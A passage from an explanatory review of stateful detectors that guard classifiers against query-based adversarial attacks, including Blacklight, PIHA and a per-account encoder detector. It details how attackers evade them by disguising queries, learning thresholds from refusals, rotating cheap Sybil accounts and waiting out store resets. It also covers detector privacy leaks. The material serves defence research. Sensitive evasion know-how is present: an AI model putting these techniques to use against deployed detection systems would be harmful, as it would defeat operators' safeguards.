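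These rows make the encoder look better than it is, because it was trained to treat pictures altered in the same eight ways as alike. It was not trained on the learned disguise, in which the attacker trains a second network to redraw each picture so that it keeps its label but has very different pixels each time. Chen and colleagues trained this network with a separate classifier, built from a tenth of the training data, rather than with the one under attack, to avoid giving the attacker an unfair advantage.

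With this disguise, NES succeeded in 76% of runs and caused only 97 alarms, just over a third of the possible number. The attacker made about 138 queries per account, compared with 51 for an undisguised attack. If the detector had used pixel distance, the figure would have been more than 1,100. The learned encoder therefore meant that the attacker needed about eight times as many accounts for the same number of queries, which is the best evidence for including it.

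An attacker might be able to trigger fewer than 97 alarms. The disguising network learned to change pixels, not to fool the encoder, and Chen and colleagues suggest that training it against a substitute encoder could make it stronger. They also suggest that the defender could train the encoder against such a network. However, the figure of 97 leaves out the 24% of runs that failed. If failed runs used as many accounts as successful ones, the attacker would need about 128 accounts for each adversarial example.

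The hybrid attack also triggered far fewer alarms than the maximum. It rarely worked, even though Chen and colleagues told the attacker how far away to sample and let it aim for the classifier's second choice of label. It failed when it had to produce a label picked at random. Chen and colleagues still saw it as a promising direction for attackers, since much of the attack runs on the attacker's own computer.

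### Models that return scores

All these tests used hard labels. Chen and colleagues state that the detector fails when the model also returns confidence scores, and they describe an attack to show why.

In the toy model from the first section, whose score is a + 2b, an attacker who wants the score at (2, 2) without querying near it could query (12, 2) and (13, 2), which return 16 and 17. The score rises by 1 for each unit of a, so the attacker can correctly infer that it is 6 ten units back. A neural network is not linear, but it is often nearly linear over short distances, and averaging estimates from several directions reduces the error. Each estimate gives the detector only one pair of similar queries, far fewer than the 50 neighbours it averages over. Chen and colleagues confirmed that a version of NES using this idea succeeds against their detector.

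An operator could respond by returning only labels, though customers who rely on the scores would lose them.

### One dataset and one kind of target

Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10. They chose it because it was the most popular dataset for such research, it needed much less computing than larger ones, and no known defence had held up on ImageNet, a far bigger collection of photographs. Later tests of this detector by Li and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues also used only CIFAR-10, because no encoder was available for anything else. The general idea can work elsewhere if someone builds a suitable encoder. Feng and colleagues describe IIoT-SDA, a 2022 detector for malware on industrial devices, which also combines a learned encoder with a store for each account.

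The detector protects against attacks on particular pictures. An attacker who would accept any mistake can submit unrelated pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right 92% of the time, so this should take about 13 pictures, which is too few for the detector to begin checking.

To defend against zero-query attacks, Chen and colleagues combined the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made with several other models. A fast transfer attack fooled this classifier 14% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary one. The detector still raised the maximum number of alarms against NES and the Boundary Attack, although the Boundary Attack succeeded in 95% of runs. Honest customers would get less accurate results, because the error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

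### How much each ban gives away

The encoder's weights are secret, and a customer cannot ask whether two pictures count as similar. An attacker could still learn something from bans by opening an account, sending 51 chosen pictures and seeing whether the host closes the account. This reveals at most one bit of information.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could learn with a better strategy. After filling the store with 50 queries, the attacker sends further queries that each have a probability p of triggering the alarm, and notes which one does. The information gained per account, in bits, is

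[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

They found that p = 1/18 yields the most information per query. The detector then bans the account after about 18 further queries, or 68 in all, and the attacker learns 0.31 × 18 ≈ 5.6 bits. Since building a substitute usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, they expect an attacker would need thousands of accounts to reconstruct the encoder this way.

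This estimate treats queries as the scarce resource, but the defence relies on accounts being scarce. An attacker with few accounts would do better with rarer triggers. At p = 1/1,000, the same formula gives 11.4 bits per account, for about 1,050 queries. Those queries would cost less than two dollars at $1.50 per thousand, the price that Chen and colleagues take from Google's image-recognition service.

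An attacker also may not need the whole encoder. It may be enough to know how strong a disguise has to be, which is a single number, and specifying a number to within one part in a hundred takes less than seven bits. The attacker can also train their own similar encoder, since the method is public.

The host can reduce what an attacker learns from the timing of a ban by delaying it. If the host closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, and no customer sends more than about a million queries, a ban can come at 21 possible moments. Each ban then reveals at most 4.4 bits, compared with a theoretical maximum of 20 without any delay. However, an attacker could send up to twice as many queries from each account and might need only half as many accounts. A finer schedule, in which each closing point is a query count 10% higher than the last, reveals at most 6.7 bits per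 ban and lowers the number of accounts needed for the best attack only from 97 to 88.

### What an attack costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much money or time an attacker would need to avoid detection with a single account. They assumed the attacker always knows whether the next query would trigger the alarm. If the store holds the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 random pictures before each query that would trigger the alarm, which pushes the earlier near-copies out of the store. The best attack would need to do this 97 times, for a total of 970,000 extra queries. At $1.50 per thousand, these would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended service. If the store instead keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times, which takes more than a year.

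These estimates assume that the attacker has perfect foresight, which favours the attacker, but also that the attacker has only one account, which favours the defender far more. Emptying the store once takes 10,000 queries, which cost $15. If a new account costs less than that, the attacker will open one instead.

The defence therefore depends on what an account costs. Phone numbers, one of the barriers Chen and colleagues had in mind, have turned out to be cheap. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports what underground suppliers charge for the text-message verification that many sites require for a new account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 97 verifications would cost about $25, $10 and $478.

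When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large supplier worked only 21% of the time, which would raise the American figure to about $120, still far below $1,500. However, these prices are for accounts on social networks, shops and similar sites, and a company that sells access to a model can ask for more than a phone number. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification, so stricter checks seem to make fake accounts more expensive.

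Attackers also need fewer accounts than they once did. Feng and colleagues defeated the detector with fewer than 25 accounts per attack, and the most efficient methods needed only two or three.

One remedy would be to compare each query with those from every account. The encoder's lists are small enough to store cheaply. Chen and colleagues calculate that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 gigabytes, at a cost of about 14 cents a month. But searching the lists is slow. Li and colleagues put a million small images into a single store and found that checking one new query took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

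## Blacklight and the shared store of query fingerprints

If new accounts cost almost nothing, a detector that keeps a separate record for each account can only slow an attacker down. Blacklight, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, keeps one store for all users and ignores who sent each query. A shared store can hold millions of images, so Blacklight needs a much faster way to find similar ones. It also refuses suspicious queries instead of closing accounts.

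### Refusing queries instead of banning accounts

An attacker who switches accounts after each ban still loses some accounts. Li and colleagues describe a more careful attacker, who first finds out how many queries trigger a ban, say 50, and then sends only 30 from each account, so a per-account detector never raises an alarm. Putting all users' queries into one store would make the older detectors too slow. It would also make PRADA less accurate, because a single query barely changes the distribution of a million distances.

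Li and colleagues chose to refuse a suspicious query and leave the account open, after considering two other responses. Banning the account punishes an honest customer severely for a false alarm and does little to stop an attacker with spare accounts. Sending back misleading answers takes extra computation, and the host might accidentally give the attacker a correct one.

Refusing queries harms honest customers less than banning accounts does, because they lose only one answer to a false alarm instead of the whole account. But the detector then has to catch nearly all of an attacker's queries, since every answer may help the attacker, whereas a ban requires catching only one query per account.

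### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight reduces each image to a short list of numbers, its fingerprint. It uses a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The same input always gives the same number, any change to the input gives an unrelated one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the input. Blacklight also mixes in *salts*, secret random values that the host chooses.

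1. Blacklight adds a salt to every colour value, wrapping round at the top of the scale, and sorts the results into bins 50 levels wide. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a small change usually leaves a value in the same bin.
2. It lines up the bin numbers row by row and slides a window along them. On a CIFAR-10 image, a window that covers 20 values and moves one place at a time gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
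3. It hashes each segment together with another salt.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint and adds them to the store.
5. If more than 25 of the 50 also appear in any one earlier fingerprint, Blacklight refuses the query. Otherwise the model receives the original, unaltered image.

The table shows a miniature version, with rows of eight pixels and windows of three. It keeps the four highest hashes and refuses a query if more than two match. The hashes are invented, and the example leaves out the salts.

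| Image | Pixel values | Bins | Hashes of the six windows | Four highest | Matches with the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 48, 60, 130, 135, 210, 90, 30, 170 | 0 1 2 2 4 1 0 3 | 31, 87, 12, 94, 58, 73 | 94, 87, 73, 58 | – |
| Near-copy | 51, 58, 133, 131, 207, 93, 28, 174 | 1 1 2 2 4 1 0 3 | 66, 87, 12, 94, 58, 73 | 94, 87, 73, 66 | 3 |
| Unrelated image | 220, 180, 95, 20, 160, 240, 110, 70 | 4 3 1 0 3 4 2 1 | 22, 81, 73, 45, 90, 17 | 90, 81, 73, 45 | 1 |

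Every pixel of the near-copy differs slightly from the original, but only the first pixel moves into another bin. That changes one hash out of six, so three of the four highest still match and Blacklight refuses the query. The unrelated image also happens to contain the sequence 1 0 3, but one match is not enough for a refusal. With windows of 20 values, such coincidences are rare except in areas of uniform colour. Li and colleagues used windows of 50 values on MNIST because its digits have large black backgrounds.

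Since hashes look random, the 50 highest are in effect a random sample of the segments. Blacklight is therefore roughly checking whether two images share more than half of their segments. In their 2020 preprint, Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that it flags a pair of images. If each image has N segments, D of them differ, and Blacklight keeps S hashes and requires more than T matches, the probability is at most

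Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For CIFAR-10 images that share 80% of their segments, the limit is practically 100%. For images that share 20%, it is below four in a million. The rates that Li and colleagues measured were close to this limit.

### Searching a million fingerprints

Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took Li and colleagues 23 minutes. Searching by fingerprint is much quicker because the store lists, for each hash, the earlier queries that contained it. Blacklight looks up the 50 hashes of a new query and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. The amount of computation hardly grows with the size of the store, provided that few images share any given hash.

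With a million CIFAR-10 fingerprints in the store, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per query on an ordinary desktop processor. The classifier took 50 milliseconds. Hashing took up nearly all of Blacklight's time, and a graphics card made it about 20 times faster.

Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million need less than two gigabytes. Li and colleagues want the design to suit services such as Facebook, which they say handles 300 million images a day. At that rate the store would grow by about 500 gigabytes a day, which a large company can afford. Blacklight empties the store periodically, for example once a day, and chooses new salts.

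### What hashing hides from an attacker

An attacker who obtained or imitated a neural encoder could calculate which small change to an image would alter its encoding most. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because its output doesn't change gradually with its input. Without the salts, the attacker also can't predict which 50 of the 3,053 segments will be in the fingerprint, so they can't target only those and have to alter more than half of all the segments.

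An attacker can change a segment's hash by moving just one of its values into another bin. On a CIFAR-10 image, about 154 well-spaced changes of this kind would affect every segment.

Faint changes to the whole image can have a similar effect. If every value moves by one level, each has about a 1 in 50 chance of changing bins, so a segment of 20 values stays intact with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If every value moves by three levels, the probability falls to 29%, too low for a match. Blacklight's security therefore depends less on keeping the hashes secret than on whether an attack can still make progress with queries that differ that much.

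### Eight attacks on four sets of images

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks, including NES and the Boundary Attack. Two of the attacks use the model's scores and six need only its labels. The researchers ran each attack 1,000 times on MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 and 500 times on ImageNet, and stopped any run that reached 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged at least one query in every run. When it refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded.

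| Images | Success with no defence | Share of Boundary Attack queries flagged | Share flagged, other seven attacks | First flag, Boundary Attack | First flag, other seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1–92% | 64% | 98–100% | query 18 | queries 2–8 |
| Traffic signs | 17–100% | 64% | 98–100% | query 22 | queries 2–8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89–100% | 64% | 97–99% | query 25 | queries 2–8 |
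| ImageNet | 20–100% | 95% | 98–100% | query 42 | queries 2–8 |

Blacklight had little to prevent in some of these tests. The label-only version of NES, for example, succeeded in only 1% of runs against an undefended MNIST model. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because every attack succeeded in at least 89% of runs without a defence.

The Boundary Attack, an unusual case, shows that which queries Blacklight refuses matters more than the share it refuses. At a detection rate of 64%, an attacker who sent 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10 would get about 36,000 answers, roughly six times as many as the attack needs on an undefended model. Yet the attack never succeeded, even when Li and colleagues raised the limit to a million queries. It starts from a different image and approaches the target slowly, so its early queries are far apart and Blacklight answers them. Blacklight refuses the later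 ones, which have to be close together.

### Attackers who know the design

Li and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising queries with random noise, shifts, rotations and zooming, a form of query blinding. Blacklight detected every attack that would have succeeded without it. However, they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged even one query, which would be enough for a host that bans accounts but not for one that only refuses flagged queries. With moderate noise, for example, the Boundary Attack still succeeded in 85% of runs on an undefended model. Blacklight flagged at least one query in each of those runs, but the published figures do not include the share of queries it would have refused.

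Detection became less reliable when the attacker could make larger changes to the image. At four times the usual limit, Blacklight detected 40% of runs of both the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, a faster attack based on it. Requiring fewer matching hashes raised detection of the Boundary Attack to 95% but left HopSkipJump at 40%, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.74%. Li and colleagues point out that changes this large exceed the difference between some pairs of ordinary images.

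Li and colleagues' strongest attacker tries to change at least one value in every segment. To do this efficiently, the attacker first sends pairs of similar queries and uses the refusals to work out the bin width and window length. Against a version of Blacklight without the salt in step 1, this attacker succeeded in up to 25% of runs. With the salt, the success rate fell to zero, even when Li and colleagues gave the attacker the bin width and window length. The queries then got past the detector, but the changes were so large that the attacker could no longer tell from the answers how to adjust the input.

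That result supports the design, but the detector's inventors built the attack themselves. The result also shows a drawback of refusing queries. Under the scheme of Chen and colleagues, an attacker loses an account for each hint about the detector, whereas under Blacklight the attacker loses only the price of the refused query. Feng and colleagues later used such hints to defeat Blacklight.

Li and colleagues also simulated attacks that need far fewer queries than any that existed at the time, by assuming the attacker could calculate the best change at each step as accurately as if they had the model's weights. One such attack finished in about six queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Another needed about three, and Blacklight detected it in 81% of runs.

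An attacker can instead stop at each refusal and wait for Blacklight to empty its store. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,121 queries and 1,092 resets, or little more than one query per reset. With one reset a day, the attack would take about three years. The other four attacks in this test would take longer, up to 180 years for the label-only version of NES. If a host had to empty its store every hour, HopSkipJump would take only about six weeks.

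### Text classifiers

Blacklight can also protect models that classify text. It replaces each word with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning, then makes a fingerprint much as it does for an image. Li and colleagues tested it on film reviews with three attacks that alter words or spelling until the classifier's output changes. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs. Blacklight caught each attack at the second query, flagged at least 99.7% of their queries and stopped every run, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%.

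Feng and colleagues confirmed the result for one of these attacks: its success rate fell from 100% to zero on 100 test samples. But the original test on text did not include an attacker who adapted to Blacklight. Independent film reviews also rarely resemble one another, but a customer who checks successive drafts of a document, or thousands of letters based on one template, would send near-copies of the kind Blacklight refuses.

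### PIHA, a variant with a perceptual hash

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also keeps a shared store and refuses similar queries, but it replaces the cryptographic hash with a *perceptual hash*, which gives similar images similar fingerprints. The detector can therefore measure how far apart two fingerprints are. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, and adds up the hues in blocks of seven by seven pixels. It then compares neighbouring blocks and records the pattern of higher and lower values.

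PIHA blurs the image and adds up blocks of it, which cancels out much of the faint noise that can disrupt Blacklight's segments. In tests by Hooda and colleagues on small images, PIHA caught more noisy queries than Blacklight at the same false-positive rate. On ImageNet, both detectors did worse once the noise exceeded about 1% of the colour range. This version of PIHA relies on hue, so it could not tell black-and-white images apart.

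Li and colleagues had rejected perceptual hashes for Blacklight. Platforms use these hashes to find altered copies of known pictures, so the hashes are designed to ignore substantial differences. In Li and colleagues' tests, a common perceptual hash called dhash wrongly flagged more than 10% of Flickr photographs and 67% of video frames. The researchers also argued that an attacker can easily reverse and manipulate hashes that preserve similarity. PIHA uses a different perceptual hash, so these false-positive rates do not apply to it directly, but it also lacks the protection of a one-way function. Feng and colleagues later defeated PIHA as well.

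### Honest customers with similar images

In a shared store, a query can collide with any query that any customer has sent since the last reset. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of queries on the four test datasets. When Li and colleagues submitted a million ImageNet pictures without a reset, the false positive rate was 0.37%. Each query would have far more chances to collide in a service that receives 300 million images a day, and nobody has measured the false positive rate at that scale.

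To find harder cases, Li and colleagues then downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, such as "teapot" and "snail". The false-positive rate averaged 0.37% and was highest for snails, at 1.01%. The rate was 1.74% on about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities.

These tests excluded exact duplicates, including about 33,000 video frames. Blacklight would refuse those too, and counting them would raise its refusal rate for video to about 7%. In practice, an app might resend an image after a lost connection, or two customers might upload the same popular picture. A host could safely answer an exact repeat if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, since an attacker would learn nothing new. Blacklight would need an extra check to recognise such repeats.

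A fixed camera is a harder problem than the YouTube videos, in which people move and camera noise may break many of the remaining matches. If a camera watches a quiet corridor and its software smooths out the noise, successive frames may share nearly all their segments. Blacklight would answer the first frame and could refuse almost every later one until the next reset. This may not be visible in an average false-positive rate, because one customer may receive most of the refusals. The host could exempt that customer from the check, but an attacker who took over the exempt account could then send near-copies freely.

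### What a shared store reveals about other customers

Blacklight's store contains salted hashes rather than pictures, and the host deletes them regularly, which reduces the harm if someone steals the store. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a shared store also lets one customer learn about another's queries through the ordinary service. Anyone with a copy of a picture can upload it and see whether Blacklight refuses it. A refusal means that somebody has probably sent the same picture, or a very similar one, since the store was last cleared.

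A test of this on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 images that simulated customers had sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent. The refusals correctly showed whether each image had been sent before. Secret salts don't help, because the host applies them to the snooper's upload as well. The snooper learns neither who sent the picture nor anything about pictures they don't already have, but the fact that someone has submitted a particular medical scan or confidential document could still be sensitive.

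Uploading a picture also adds its fingerprint to the shared store, so a malicious customer could make Blacklight refuse other people's queries by sending the same pictures first. If the host banned accounts for such matches, that customer could get innocent people banned, which is another reason to combine a shared store with refusals rather than bans.

A separate store for each account avoids both problems but makes the defence vulnerable to Sybil accounts again. Debenedetti and colleagues see a strong tension between security and privacy. They suggest Blacklight could wait for a random number of similar queries before refusing one, so that a single refusal would reveal less, but they did not test the idea. Each extra query that Blacklight let through would also give an attacker another useful answer.

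## The 2023 test in which four detectors failed

Blacklight refuses queries instead of banning accounts, so an attacker can easily find out what it will accept. Feng and colleagues used this weakness to build a general attack method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). They used it against Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA, the malware detector, all of which refuse suspicious queries. They used simpler methods against the per-account detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which bans accounts. For each of the four detectors, at least one attack succeeded in 99% or more of runs.

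### What a refusal gives away

These detectors refuse a query if its similarity to earlier ones exceeds a threshold. The attacker cannot see the threshold, but each reply shows whether the query was above or below it. Each reply gives at most one bit of information, so seven replies could in principle locate the threshold to within one part in a hundred. Real attacks need more replies, because the detector may refuse one query and answer another with the same amount of noise.

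Earlier attackers who used query blinding had to guess how strongly to disguise their queries. The attacker in the 2023 test uses the replies to find roughly the smallest difference between queries that gets through, then spaces the attack's queries that far apart. If the detector still refuses one, the attacker sends another in its place. The attacker does not need to know which detector the host uses, or whether it uses one at all.

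In the toy model from the first section, whose score is a + 2b, the attacker measured the slope at (2, 2) with two queries 0.1 units away. Suppose a detector refuses any query within 1 unit of an earlier one. The attacker can instead query (3.1, 2) and (2, 3.1), which return 7.1 and 8.2. These are 1.1 and 2.2 above the score of 6 at (2, 2), so the attacker again finds that b counts for twice as much as a. On a real network, which is not linear, the wider spacing makes the estimate less accurate, so the attacker needs more queries. The detector stops the attack only if it forces the queries so far apart that the answers are useless for estimating the slope.

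### How the test worked

Feng and colleagues kept every detector running throughout each attack, including during the queries used only to find the threshold. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per attack and tried each attack on 100 samples. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of face photographs of 307 people. They tested IIoT-SDA on a malware classifier and the per-account detector only on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

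The six attacks were NES, Square, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that samples its noise from fewer dimensions. Square changes random square patches of the image, and SurFree searches in random directions without estimating a slope. NES and Square had access to the model's confidence scores, while the other four had access only to its labels. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to make the model output a particular wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label.

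In the basic version of the test, the attack stopped at the first refusal. Feng and colleagues also tried a version that replaced refused queries and continued without using the replies to learn the threshold. The table shows how often each version succeeded against Blacklight.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, gives up | CIFAR-10, only retries | CIFAR-10, adapts fully | ImageNet, gives up | ImageNet, only retries | ImageNet, adapts fully |
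|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 0% | 71% | 93% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 7% | 98% | 0% | 28% | 38% |

Retrying achieved nothing for NES, Square, HopSkipJump and QEBA, so their success came from learning the threshold. On CIFAR-10, however, SurFree did almost as well by simply retrying as by learning the threshold, so Blacklight was already weak against a persistent attacker who made no effort to study it. The 0% in the basic test is partly due to attacks stopping too early.

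On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and QEBA failed in half or more of their runs. In their successful runs, HopSkipJump averaged about 28,000 queries and QEBA about 38,000, compared with fewer than 2,000 on CIFAR-10. With 100 images per attack, the true rate behind a reported 50% could easily be 40% or 60%. Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of Blacklight with 1,000 images, and no result changed by more than four percentage points.

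PIHA did no better overall. Fully adapted attacks succeeded against it in 67% to 99% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 46% to 100% on ImageNet. On the face photographs, they succeeded in 73% to 100% of runs against Blacklight and 70% to 100% against PIHA. Against IIoT-SDA, five of the adapted attacks succeeded in at least 97% of runs and the Boundary Attack in 30%. But IIoT-SDA was already weak, since SurFree succeeded against it in 91% of runs without adaptation.

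Feng and colleagues also tested attacks on text. Blacklight completely stopped an attack that replaces words with synonyms, but a version of the attack adapted to control how many edits separated its queries succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might notice. The researchers call the result preliminary.

### Repeat tests by other researchers

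While testing their own detector, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024, *AdvQDet*) ran the same six adapted attacks. Success rates ranged from 37% to 100% against Blacklight and from 39% to 100% against PIHA. The Boundary Attack on ImageNet again had the lowest success rate against both, but HopSkipJump beat Blacklight on ImageNet in 93% of runs, compared with 50% in the original study.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports much less success with the method. Adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack both failed against Blacklight on all 20 CIFAR-10 images tested, and succeeded on 35% and 55% of 20 ImageNet images. Samples this small give only rough rates, but a fall from above 80% to zero is too large to be due to chance. A more likely reason is that these attacks were slow, needing about 20,000 to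 35,000 queries even without a detector. The limit of 50,000 queries left little room for the extra queries needed to evade one. In the original study, the same two attacks averaged 1,615 and 3,302 queries on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight running.

Lee and colleagues also object that the adapted attacks succeed only by adding so much noise that they defeat the purpose of an adversarial example. But noise in the intermediate queries does not matter to an attacker, who needs only the finished image to look right. Feng and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the finished image stayed within the usual distance limit, though a careful viewer may still notice changes of that size.

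*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports average attack success rates of 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, compared with 4% against its own detector, which examines chains of related queries. These averages confirm the 2023 results less than they appear to, because the Blacklight and PIHA figures for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces are identical to those from 2023 and so are not independent evidence. The results on handwritten digits are new, and there the adapted attacks' success rate against Blacklight ranged from 2% of runs for NES to 87% for QEBA.

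### Why the earlier estimate of leakage no longer applied

Chen, Carlini and Wagner had estimated that bans leak about 5.6 bits per account and expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to exploit the leak. That estimate rests on two assumptions that do not fit the 2023 attack.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker loses an account for each piece of information gained, but a refusal costs only about 0.15 cents at the price they used for Google's image-recognition service. They also assumed that the attacker has to reconstruct the encoder, but the attacker only needs to know how far apart queries must be to get through. Blacklight's secret salts failed to protect it for the same reason. They hide which parts of an image the fingerprint covers, but the attacker can still see whether a query got through.

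Feng and colleagues could attack the per-account detector without learning its threshold. They first checked whether the host banned accounts and kept a separate store for each, which took about 50 queries and one extra account. They then ran the ordinary attacks, switching accounts after each ban. The table compares their results with those of Chen and colleagues, who counted alarms. The attacker would have lost an account with each alarm.

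| Attack | Queries, 2019 test | Alarms, 2019 test | Queries, 2023 test | Accounts, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 861 | 18 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 680 | 14 |
| HopSkipJump | not tested | not tested | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | not tested | not tested | 948 | 19 |
| SurFree | not tested | not tested | 146 | 3 |
| Square | not tested | not tested | 67 | 2 |

Square succeeded in 98% of runs and the other attacks in all of them. The detector was still catching attackers about as fast as its design allows, roughly once every 50 queries in both tests. The number of accounts fell because the attacks were much shorter.

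Feng and colleagues attribute this to better attacks, and SurFree and Square finish very quickly. But NES and the Boundary Attack are the same attacks that Chen and colleagues used, so their improvement must come largely from easier conditions. In 2019 both attacks received only labels and had to produce a particular wrong label. In 2023 NES received confidence scores, a setting that the detector's inventors warned might be harder to defend, and the Boundary Attack could produce any wrong label.

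HopSkipJump gives a fairer comparison because it used only the model's labels and had to make the model output a particular one. It needed about a fourteenth as many queries as the Boundary Attack had in 2019, although the two studies measured the size of the change to the image differently. Newer attacks therefore explain a good part of the fall, even without the easier conditions. The 21 accounts would cost about $5.50 at 26 cents each, the average American price for a phone verification in the Cambridge study.

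The host could ban accounts sooner by comparing each query with fewer than 50 neighbours. Feng and colleagues reject this because, according to Chen and colleagues' own analysis, it would sharply raise the number of false alarms. Even if the host could ban an account every 25 queries, SurFree would still need only a handful of accounts.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight, first by lowering the share of matching hashes that triggers a refusal from a half to about a third. On roughly a million small photographs, the share of legitimate queries that Blacklight refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At that rate, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly refuse 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. Every adapted attack still succeeded in more than 63% of runs. The attacks adjusted to the stricter threshold by spacing their queries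 further apart, without any change to the method.

The same six researchers later proved that no choice of threshold avoids this trade-off. In the simplest version of their argument, the detector measures distance directly and flags any two pictures closer together than a threshold τ. It can therefore catch an attacker's noisy copy only if the noise is shorter than τ. But a large τ also flags pairs of unrelated natural pictures. If M is the average distance between two natural pictures and the detector flags a share α of such pairs, a standard result in probability called Markov's inequality gives

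τ ≤ M / (1 − α)

Any noise longer than this limit escapes detection. If M is 10, the limit is 10.02 when α is 0.2% and 10.09 when α is 0.9%, so accepting more than four times as many false alarms barely raises it. The limit also overstates what a defender can achieve, because a threshold close to the average distance would in practice flag about half of all natural pairs. Real detectors therefore have to operate well below the limit that Hooda and colleagues proved.

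Changing how Blacklight makes its fingerprints did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of bin width and window length, adjusting the threshold each time to keep false positives at 0.2%. Every attack still succeeded in at least 80% of runs. They also replaced the fingerprints with two widely used perceptual hashes, pHash and Facebook's PDQ. The adapted NES attack succeeded 99% of the time against pHash and 96% against PDQ. These changes alter which pictures count as similar, but the attacker can learn the new rule by seeing which queries are refused.

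On CIFAR-10, combining Blacklight and PIHA lowered the success rates of five of the six attacks by only one to nine percentage points compared with the better of the two detectors alone. Square still succeeded in 95% of runs, and even SurFree, the least successful attack, succeeded in 63%. An attacker sees only that one of the detectors has refused a query, so they can treat the pair as a single, slightly stricter detector. Combining the detectors also exposes honest customers to false alarms from both.

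A host could instead hide its refusals by sending random answers to suspicious queries. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. They also point out that someone who merely sends the same picture twice could get a wrong label for it.

Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the answer the model gave to the earlier, similar query. An honest customer would usually still get the right label, and the attacker would learn nothing new about the model. This seems better suited to services that return only labels. If a service also returned confidence scores, an attacker who got identical scores for two different pictures could tell that the second answer was a repeat.

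Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. They call the test's visible refusal a strong assumption, because a detector can respond in other ways. This objection limits what the test proves about detectors in general, but it may not help Blacklight, because they report bypassing it without relying on refusals. Lee and colleagues also describe a modified Boundary Attack that gets past Blacklight after little probing, even with its secret salts. Blacklight's inventors had tried a similar idea and found that it never succeeded. Lee and colleagues show an example image but give no success rate, so the disagreement remains open.

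None of the repairs increased the attacker's penalty for a refused query. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that counting all queries equally understates the consequences for the attacker, because a query that the system flags as bad can lead to slower service or a suspended account. The attacks it introduces cause 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some need far more queries in total.

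A host that uses Blacklight could apply the same reasoning by counting refusals. In one adapted NES attack on ImageNet that Li, Zhang and colleagues traced, 97.4% of the queries got past Blacklight. The attack needed 3,075 queries, so Blacklight still refused about 80. It would refuse about 11 from an honest customer who sent as many, at the 0.37% false-positive rate that Li and colleagues measured on a million ImageNet pictures. A host could notice that difference if all the queries came from one account. But an attacker could spread the refusals across Sybil accounts, and a customer who uploads video could easily have more refusals than the attacker. None of the four detectors combined a shared store with bans, so the 2023 test does not show how well this would work.

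### What the attacks cost

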